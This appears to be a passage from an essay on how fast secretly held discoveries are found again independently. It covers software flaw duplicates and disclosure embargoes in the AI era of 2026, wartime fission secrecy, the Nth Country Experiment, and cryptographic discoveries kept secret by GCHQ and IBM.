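RAND's collection held flaws that skilled researchers had found and turned into working exploits, while the public databases hold whatever people chose to report, including many flaws that fairly basic methods can find. Dave Aitel, who ran the security firm Immunity, objected that many of the flaws in the Harvard data seemed to come from fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk input until it crashes. He also argued that duplicate finds among people hunting for rewards are weak evidence about whether a rival intelligence agency has the same flaw. He told CyberScoop that answering that question would require security clearances from the United States, China and Russia.

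Herr and colleagues reply that when two people find a flaw with the same tool, it still counts as a rediscovery, because attackers can use the tool too. They also mention the one sample that comes close to answering Aitel's question. When hackers leaked tools from the US National Security Agency, others already knew about one of the five serious flaws among them and had used it, and it had been patched. That is 20 percent, but five flaws are far too few to estimate a rate, and nobody outside the agency knows what other flaws it held.

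The time periods also differ. RAND's 5.7 percent covers a year, while the share of Chrome flaws with duplicates covers only the weeks or months before a fix became public. If that window averaged two months and people kept finding the flaws at the same pace, they would find about half of them again within a year (1 − 0.892⁶). The pace probably slows, since more than 60 percent of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report. But a short window also makes early duplicates look more common, because it leaves out later ones. The yearly figure for Chrome could be almost anywhere between 11 and 50 percent.

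RAND's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. If outsiders found 5.7 percent of the flaws every year, the average flaw would stay secret for more than seventeen years. RAND's average was 6.9 years, which implies that about 14 percent become public each year. Some of the difference may come from flaws that stopped being secret without a rival finding them, for example through a leak. The 5.7 percent figure is still best treated as a low estimate.

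All of these studies leave out rediscoveries that were kept secret. If a foreign agency had found half the flaws in RAND's collection and kept quiet, the result would have been the same.

Hidden flaws are found again much more often when more people are searching. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research finding that valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately during the Covid-19 pandemic, when many more people began hunting for flaws for rewards. This is expected, because doubling the number of searchers roughly quadruples the number of pairs who could find the same flaw. In 2026, AI tools increased searching far more than the pandemic did.

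### What changed in 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly published flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of people and groups credited with finding them rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70 percent of the credits went to finders who had never been credited before. The timing of the increase is consistent with AI being a cause, but few records list the tool used to find the flaw, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

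In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in an online store. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet, given that ten honest people had already reported it. But he chose this case because it was striking, and an online store that anyone can probe is an easier target than most.

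Maintainers of major projects describe the same pattern. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), complains in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's private security list because different people run the same tools. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find bugs of this kind on the same day. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior kernel developer, wrote on a security mailing list that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix.

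Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, a program for sharing files between computers, was the only one of these maintainers to offer a rate. He estimated that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is well above the 2017 average, but it is one developer's impression, and the 2017 count did not include Samba. In a dissenting reply, a writer signing as ROI AI (2026) said they had sent a dozen or so flaws to one major project and no one had yet called any of them a duplicate. The writer had seen little evidence of the problem, and suggested that any duplicates help maintainers decide what to fix first.

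A serious flaw that has gone unnoticed for ten years is less likely to stay hidden for another ten than it once seemed. Where the age of the code is known, people reported such flaws 6 to 11 times as often in the summer and early fall of 2026 as in 2025. Even before AI, the time a flaw had gone unnoticed was an uncertain guide to how long it would stay hidden. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014.

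### The Linux embargo

The Linux flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag was not a case of AI-era rediscovery, although it is one of the best-known supposed examples. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported the serious flaw in late April 2026. The companies and volunteers who distribute Linux agreed to keep it private until May 12 while they prepared fixes. On May 7, within hours of that agreement, someone else published a working attack on part of it. Kim then released the details early, before the distributors had patches ready. The Decoder reported that third parties had discovered the same class of flaw independently.

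SiCk, the person responsible, gave a different account that day in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026). According to SiCk, a developer had already posted one of the fixes in the kernel's public code, and another researcher remarked publicly that it resembled a recently disclosed flaw. SiCk read the fix, recognized what it repaired and built the attack from it, without knowing about the embargo. iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* adds that SiCk used no AI, though its headline's description of a parallel discovery conflicts with SiCk's account.

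So the embargo failed because the fix revealed the flaw, not because rediscovery time had shortened. This is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The code was open to everyone, and the fix showed SiCk where to look. Kim's own discovery was not wholly independent either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, he had gone looking for similar flaws after another researcher, Taeyang Lee, found the earlier one. Some of the duplicates that maintainers now see probably arise the same way, when a recent disclosure leads many people to search one small area.

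### Do different AI models find the same flaws?

A test published in November 2026 by Echo, a company that sells software security, suggests that different AI tools find mostly different flaws. If everyone's tools found the same ones, keeping quiet about a flaw would achieve almost nothing. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Echo gave three models the same code from three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues after removing repeats and false alarms. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one.

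The overlap is larger than this suggests. The three models made 143 finds among the 121 issues (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), and 43 of those finds, or 30 percent, were of an issue that at least one other model also found. On average, each pair of models shared about eight issues out of roughly 48 each, so a second model had about a 16 percent chance of finding an issue that the first had found. That chance is low for one rival, but only one of many searchers has to succeed. If ten people each had an independent 16 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83 percent.

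The same numbers give a rough idea of how many issues the models missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and two catches of 48 with eight animals in common imply a population of about 300. The estimate is crude, since some of Echo's potential issues may not be real flaws and some are harder to find than others. But it is consistent with the public records, in which Lbath and colleagues found no sign so far that searchers are running out of flaws.

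An experiment at another company, AISLE, produced far more agreement. AISLE had used AI to find hundreds of flaws in public software. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) selected 95 of these and tested whether ten small, cheap models could find them again. The best model found 65, or 68 percent, in four attempts. But the researchers had told every model which files to examine, which removes much of the difficulty of a real search. They had also picked only flaws that an AI had already found once.

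The models' results varied by flaw. In one version of the test, all ten models found 21 of the flaws and none found 11 others. Most of the flaws that every model found were in web applications, and most of those that every model missed were in older infrastructure code written in C. In 62 percent of the cases where a model found a flaw, it also missed that flaw on at least one of its four identical attempts. Comparing single attempts will therefore understate how much the models' findings overlap.

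A smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), used six flaws associated with Anthropic's Mythos model. Given three attempts at each flaw, GPT-5.5 found three of the six again and Claude Opus 4.7 found one.

When someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, the chance that others have found it too depends on how hard it was to find. If a cheap model finds it on nearly every attempt, other people almost certainly have it already. If finding it took an unusual idea and many failed attempts, the finder may be the only one who knows about it for some time. A sensible test would be to run several other models on the same code without hints. Few discoverers in other fields can do anything comparable.

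### Found again, but seldom used

Most known flaws never lead to a recorded attack. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and confirmed attacks using 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. That is about the same as the rate for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Google's threat researchers saw attackers use a much smaller share, 0.23 percent, of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

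VulnCheck listed nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, while Google recorded 141 in the first eight months. Most of the gap is probably due to the two organizations keeping separate catalogues. Both figures will rise as attackers exploit more of the recently disclosed flaws, and neither includes undetected attacks.

These percentages also can't measure how safe it is to leave a flaw unreported, because they describe flaws that became public, usually with a fix available. A flaw that nobody can patch may be much more valuable to an attacker.

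Someone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret would learn more from the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using before publication. VulnCheck puts this share at 23 percent for the first half of 2026, down from 29 percent in 2025, counting attacks on the day of publication. In those cases, an attacker had probably found the flaw or learned of it privately. For the rest, the first known attack came later, and publication may have helped cause it. Some earlier attacks will have gone unnoticed because defenders did not yet know what to look for.

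Google's researchers likewise think most of the recent growth in attacks involves flaws that are already public. They suggest attackers may be using AI to study announcements and fixes. Anand used AI to study a published fix for React, a widely used web framework, and had a working attack in 30 minutes. In RAND's older collection, the median time to develop an exploit was 22 days.

Yet the public records do not show attackers speeding up overall. Lbath and colleagues found that flaws added to the US government's list of exploited flaws within 90 days of publication are typically added after 2 to 5 days, and that this delay has not changed since 2022. They suggest that defenders may be coping with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, but the data are not enough to tell which.

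### How long silence protects anyone

Each of these estimates implies a different length of time that a flaw stays secret. The table below converts them to a common scale. The first row uses RAND's own figures, and the other rows assume that the chance of rediscovery stays constant. The Chrome row also assumes a two-month window, and the Samba row assumes that the duplicates arrive within 90 days.

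| Basis for the estimate | Found by someone else within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, share of a private stock | Under 1% | 5.7% |
| RAND, average life of 6.9 years | 4% | 14% |
| Chrome, 10.8% in two months | 16% | 50% |
| Samba in 2026, "maybe a third" | 33% | 80% |

Before AI-assisted searching, someone who knew of a well-hidden flaw could reasonably expect it to stay secret for years. A few weeks now seems more realistic for a flaw that common tools can find, and a few days for one like Anand's. The figures for flaws that are hard to find are much less certain, because RAND's data ended in 2016 and the maintainers' recent comments are mostly about flaws that many people can find.

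Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the maintainers privately and keep the details from the public until a fix is ready, so that attackers have to find the flaw themselves. Keeping the details from the maintainers too leaves the flaw in place for someone hostile to find. Most people with a dangerous idea face a harder choice, because few other dangers are as easy to repair. For example, a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm may affect thousands of products at once.

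Software flaws are probably rediscovered more often than most other dangerous ideas would be. Thousands of people scan the same public code, and a computer can confirm a flaw in seconds. If an idea needs a laboratory to test, fewer people will search for it and they will get results more slowly.

### Changing the 90-day norm

Anand argues that the 90-day window is obsolete. He wants companies to treat every critical flaw as an emergency as soon as it is reported, and researchers to press for shorter deadlines. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wrote that his projects already limit embargoes to 90 days and that their procedures were "bursting at the seams." He was tempted to go further, assume that anyone could repeat an AI-assisted discovery, and stop handling such reports in secret. The Linux kernel project has since adopted rules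 that send AI-found bugs to public channels, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes.

But a shorter period of secrecy helps only if someone writes the fix. The developer Greg Dahlman, quoted in iTNews, objects that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to repair, and that dropping embargoes would not correct this. The records support his objection. The Zero Day Initiative passes flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days, and the median time to a fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. When finders send reports in bulk to outside maintainers, only 5 to 26 percent lead to a fix. In *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, VulnCheck's Garrity tracked 1,611 AI-found flaws against a 90-day deadline and counted 27 released patches by July 21, though some of the deadlines may not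 yet have passed.

Bagnall separately argues for continuing to coordinate fixes, even if secrecy about the flaws stops working. AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so the first distributor to release a patch endangers users of all the others. Everyone who ships the software should therefore release the fix at the same time. The failure of the Linux embargo supports this view, because the trouble began when a fix became public before the distributors were ready.

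Some companies have responded to the flood of reports by making them harder to submit. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each flaw, and other programs require deposits or limit newcomers. Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model of these rules and found that attackers reach more of the serious flaws first. Attackers never file reports, so the rules burden only honest searchers, some of whom give up. A company still benefits from the rules if sorting through reports is expensive enough, but companies with the most to lose from an attack are the least likely to benefit.

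OpenAI proposed a more elaborate form of coordinated disclosure in October 2026, for critical flaws in software that many products share. It grew out of a two-month effort to repair two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the plan's five stages:

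1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having advanced AI models try to get around it.
2. Organizations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, get an early warning.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. The maintainers widen the circle to more distributors and operators.
5. After releasing the fix, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

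The maintainers decide which organizations to tell first based on how many people each one protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only the details it needs for its task. This resembles Critch's advice to tell more people gradually, except that each new participant has a specific job.

The plan sets no fixed number of days. Participants would reconsider the timetable if attackers started using the flaw, the flaw leaked, a public patch revealed it, or work on the fix stalled. That list doesn't include a second discovery, although Wiz had just made one, and the duplicate reports of 2026 suggest it should. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how long the window should be, and how to weigh the benefit of warning more defenders early against the greater risk of a leak.

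## Archives: nuclear and cryptographic discoveries that were kept secret

When a government opens its old files, historians can compare the date when one group made a discovery and kept it secret with the date when someone else made it independently. The gap is roughly the delay that secrecy produced. In nuclear physics and cryptography, these gaps range from zero to sixteen years. Historians can also learn from the files what the first group did with that time, which they can't learn from counts of patents and software flaws.

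### Szilard's request and Joliot's answer

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's invented history, really did ask other scientists to stop publishing. Weart reconstructed the story from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). From 1933 Szilard looked for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up sets off others. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

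Leading British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent, and they thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he was then considering, but the general idea he was keeping secret was correct.

That changed in January 1939, when Szilard, by then in New York, heard that chemists and physicists in Europe had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by preparing for the worst.

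On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. He warned that fission might release neutrons, that these might split further nuclei, and that bombs might follow. He promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

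The Columbia physicists had just reached the same result. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who reluctantly asked the journal to delay printing. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

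Szilard and his friends then made a more careful proposal, which the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled to Halban. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept, but he agreed to try.

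Joliot's group refused, and Weart lists their reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle.
- The group expected others to publish first, which could cost them funding for research on nuclear power.
- The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, without a word from Fermi or Bohr.
- Copies sent around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists already understood why chain reactions mattered.
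- They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

They also relied on a mistaken news report that the Washington group had already announced the important result. That group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot still decided to publish.

On April 22 the French group reported that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, and the Columbia group had estimated about two. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and its overestimate helped start official uranium research in Britain and Germany, which would soon be at war. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office.

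This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one group could release what nearly everyone else had agreed to hold back. The French were more optimistic about the danger, but they also doubted that the others would keep their word, and Szilard had given them little reason to think they would.

Weart found that only Fermi's group and Joliot's group in France were measuring neutrons from fission, although both believed that laboratories everywhere were doing so. This mistaken belief gave Joliot's group a reason to publish quickly.

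### How American journals came to hold back papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research almost as before. Szilard hoped that a new government committee on uranium would impose secrecy. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

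Szilard had already begun withholding research. In February 1940 he finished a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. He knew that he was asking more of a student than of a famous professor, and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists for the papers they could not publish.

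In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had not realized that the element offered a route to a bomb, and he agreed to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not seen the connection to fission. British scientists protested the letter's publication.

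Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, finally set up a working system for screening fission papers. He persuaded a committee of the National Research Council to consider censorship, became chairman of its uranium subcommittee, and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors would send him any paper on fission, and his committee would circulate it by mail, then either clear it or restrict it to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the restricted papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, he controlled what American journals printed about fission, without government involvement.

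Breit succeeded partly because France was falling to the German army as he wrote. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit's plan also answered two of Joliot's objections, because it came from an official body rather than two refugees and it protected each author's claim to be first. The system lasted, and according to Inference (2021), the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war.

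The delay was much shorter for some of these ideas than for others. Szilard withheld his reactor paper in February 1940, but in December 1939 Werner Heisenberg had already told the German army how a reactor might work. French and Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In July 1940, about two months after Turner had his idea, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported to the German army that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for an explosive. He got some details wrong, but his central idea was the same as Turner's.

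Silence could not keep the basic ideas from Germany's best physicists, but it may still have had some effect in these cases. Officials in Berlin and Moscow would have learned from a published American paper that respected foreign scientists took the subject seriously, and Weart thinks publishing Szilard's calculations would have greatly encouraged reactor research in several countries.

### Did a missing measurement slow the German project?

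The secret most likely to have mattered was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor fueled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and the result stayed secret.

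In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg. Their figure for carbon was about two and a half times as high as Fermi's, and they concluded that graphite would not work. Germany relied instead on heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart argued in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data, translated thirteen German reports, and concluded that Bothe was wrong about carbon but right about German graphite, which contained too much boron, a strong neutron absorber. Correcting his data lowers the figure for his graphite by only about a sixth, and it remains well above the figures for every American graphite that Fermi tested.

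The Germans also found the impurity themselves. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle reported that Bothe's graphite contained boron. A German army review in February 1942 acknowledged this but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was also very short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because it needed coke to make steel.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. Their encouraging figure of 1940 was close to the modern one, but Park and colleagues think errors in the experiment produced it. When physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got a figure more than 60 percent higher. Szilard himself wrote in February 1941 that other moderators seemed more promising. Graphite remained an option because a Pennsylvania oil company had an unusually pure coke and a government order gave the project priority over every other customer.

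In 1939 Heisenberg had predicted almost exactly the figure that Fermi measured. If the Germans had seen Fermi's result, they would have had good reason to blame Bothe's graphite rather than carbon itself. Hanle gave them the same reason about a year later, so the secrecy prolonged their confusion on this point by roughly a year. Even with Fermi's result, Germany would still have needed a source of pure graphite during that year.

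Park and colleagues make the stronger case, but they cannot rule out Weart's. An encouraging American result might have raised the German project's priority in 1940, when Germany was winning the war and its shortages were less severe. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940. Graphite may not have been decisive, though. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes historian Mark Walker's view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists believed no bomb would be ready in time for the war. Some physicists dispute this and think the German scientists understood bombs poorly.

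Secrecy also harmed both sides. The German army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. This case fits Kantrowitz's warning that errors survive in secret projects. The American silence left allies uninformed. French physicists who had escaped to England remained committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

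### The letter about missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. After joining the air force, he kept trying to follow uranium research. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science and, in April 1942, to Joseph Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one without delay.

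Flerov had much better evidence of secrecy than someone who sees nobody working on an idea, because well-known, productive physicists had all stopped publishing at about the same time. A subject that nobody has ever written about gives no such signal. He could still have been wrong, because the war might have moved them to radar or other work.

His own discovery had also met with silence. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin's recollection that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The quotation comes from a memoir by the American weapons scientist Herbert York, so it is secondhand and dates from long after the events.

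Breit's censorship thus created something close to an attention hazard, because the absence of papers drew attention to the subject it was meant to hide. But Flerov's letter alone did not start the Soviet program. According to an archive's introduction to a later letter by Kurchatov, Stalin began a small effort in late 1942 and early 1943 after pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the secret British and American work. Spies could have alerted him even if the journals had continued to print harmless papers on fission.

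Publication had also alerted people. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov wrote to Stalin, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the Soviet military to develop atomic energy, basing his case on recent papers, most of them from abroad. Flerov later raised the alarm because foreign scientists had stopped publishing. A physicist who wants to avoid alerting others in either way would have to stay silent before the subject attracts attention, as Szilard had hoped to do.

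### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb could work, and what remained secret was how to make one. Many of the scientists who had built it thought these secrets would not last. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept." In the fall of 1945, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found, which displeased the War Department.

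In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, a center of American weapons research, tested a version of this claim. According to the Nuclear Museum, it wanted to know whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might follow France, the fourth to test a bomb.

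The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records. Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's reaction in person might have told them whether they were on the right track.

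The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took about three, including part-time work, and ended in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test. The official verdict was that the physicists had succeeded, and the State Department called their result "a workable nuclear weapons design." James Frank, a weapons designer who helped run the experiment, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang," on the same order of magnitude as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

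This was strong evidence that keeping the design secret would not by itself stop a determined state. But the experiment tested only part of what a country would have to do. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that the participants did not actually build a bomb. They did not have to assemble anything safely or obtain the special materials, which the National Security Archive considers the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

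The three were also unusually able. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, and placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also draw on two decades of published research in related fields that the wartime scientists had lacked, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. One team's success does not show how often other teams would fail.

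Dobson did not learn that the design would have worked until Frank told him. A team elsewhere would have had no one to confirm this, and would have had to trust its own judgment or run a test that others might detect. Uncertainty about whether an idea is true can therefore delay people even after they have rediscovered it.

The government still kept the results secret. Frank could say that the team had succeeded using only open sources, but everything else remained classified, including the list of publications the team had used. This was reasonable, because a list of the most useful public sources would have been an attention hazard.

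### Secret discoveries in cryptography

The dates of discovery are clearer for cryptography than for fission, because mathematicians at different institutions arrived at almost the same methods. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, sometimes by courier. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second, private key that decrypts it.

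James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a secret report of January 1970 that people could in principle send secret messages without first sharing a key. He had been thinking about a wartime report on a telephone system in which the recipient hid the message by adding noise to the line. Ellis had no practical method, but in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His method relies on computers being able to multiply two large prime numbers easily but having great difficulty recovering them from the product. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to create a shared key by exchanging messages that anyone could read.

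Outsiders soon found all three ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method of key exchange in November 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently begun work on exchanging keys in public. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

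Much depended on posing the problem. Once Ellis had described what such a system would need to do, Cocks, a capable newcomer, found one in an evening. Diffie and Hellman's paper described the requirements publicly, and RSA followed within months.

Historians can see little that GCHQ gained from being first. Its computers were too slow to make the methods attractive, and Williamson delayed writing up part of his work because he had begun to doubt that the approach was secure. Publishing would have let many other mathematicians look for a flaw. Secrecy also delayed a technology that later protected online shopping and banking. A spy agency may not see that delay as a loss, since strong encryption also protects the messages it wants to read.

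The other secret was a method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences occur more often than they would by chance, which reveals information about the key. In the early 1970s IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The designers knew about the technique by 1974 and strengthened the cipher against it. After discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the reasons for its design secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack.

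Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and presented it in 1990. DES resisted it far better than several other ciphers did, and their best attack on full DES was impractical because it needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages. Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that the team had designed it to resist the technique.

The sixteen years of silence protected other ciphers from attackers who had not found the technique, but also left designers elsewhere unaware that their ciphers were vulnerable. Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir broke versions of it with the same method. The secrecy also encouraged some critics to believe, wrongly, that the NSA had weakened unexplained parts of DES. The changes had made DES more resistant to this attack.

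The nuclear and cryptographic gaps compare as follows:

| What the first group kept secret | First group | Independent discovery | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Columbia, March 1939 | Joliot's group, March 1939 | 0 |
| A reactor could probably work | Szilard, February 1940 | Heisenberg, December 1939 | 0 (Heisenberg was earlier) |
| A reactor could make a new explosive element | Turner, May 1940 | Weizsäcker, July 1940 | 0.2 |
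| Impurity, not carbon, was the problem with graphite | Anderson and Fermi's result, spring 1940 | Hanle, April 1941 | About 1 |
| Public-key cryptography is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Nearly 7 |
| Encryption using large primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Nearly 4 |
| Key exchange in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 2 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 |

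The graphite row is the least exact because Anderson and Fermi did not set out to explain the German result. The four cryptographic gaps average about seven years, which would correspond to a rediscovery rate of roughly 14 percent a year. This estimate is very rough because three of the four gaps come from one agency and one line of work. The table cannot include secrets that nobody rediscovered or that an agency still keeps, so true delays may be longer.

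The two fields may have differed because nuclear physicists in several countries had read about fission in early 1939 and understood its importance at once, whereas few people outside intelligence agencies studied cryptography in the early 1970s. As more academics took it up, the agencies found it harder to keep their lead.

### The weaknesses found in 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed because they are in the underlying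 mathematics. They do not affect the new American post-quantum standards.

The companies told the US government first, then consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Before the companies spoke, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid," according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

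Anthropic handled another set of results differently, publishing four papers on November 30 about lattice cryptography, the type of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The papers included a theoretical attack for quantum computers, and publication let outside experts examine it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, a group of cryptographers found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the standards. No realistic computer could perform nearly that many. IBM, which helped develop the standards, and Britain's NCSC also saw no practical threat.

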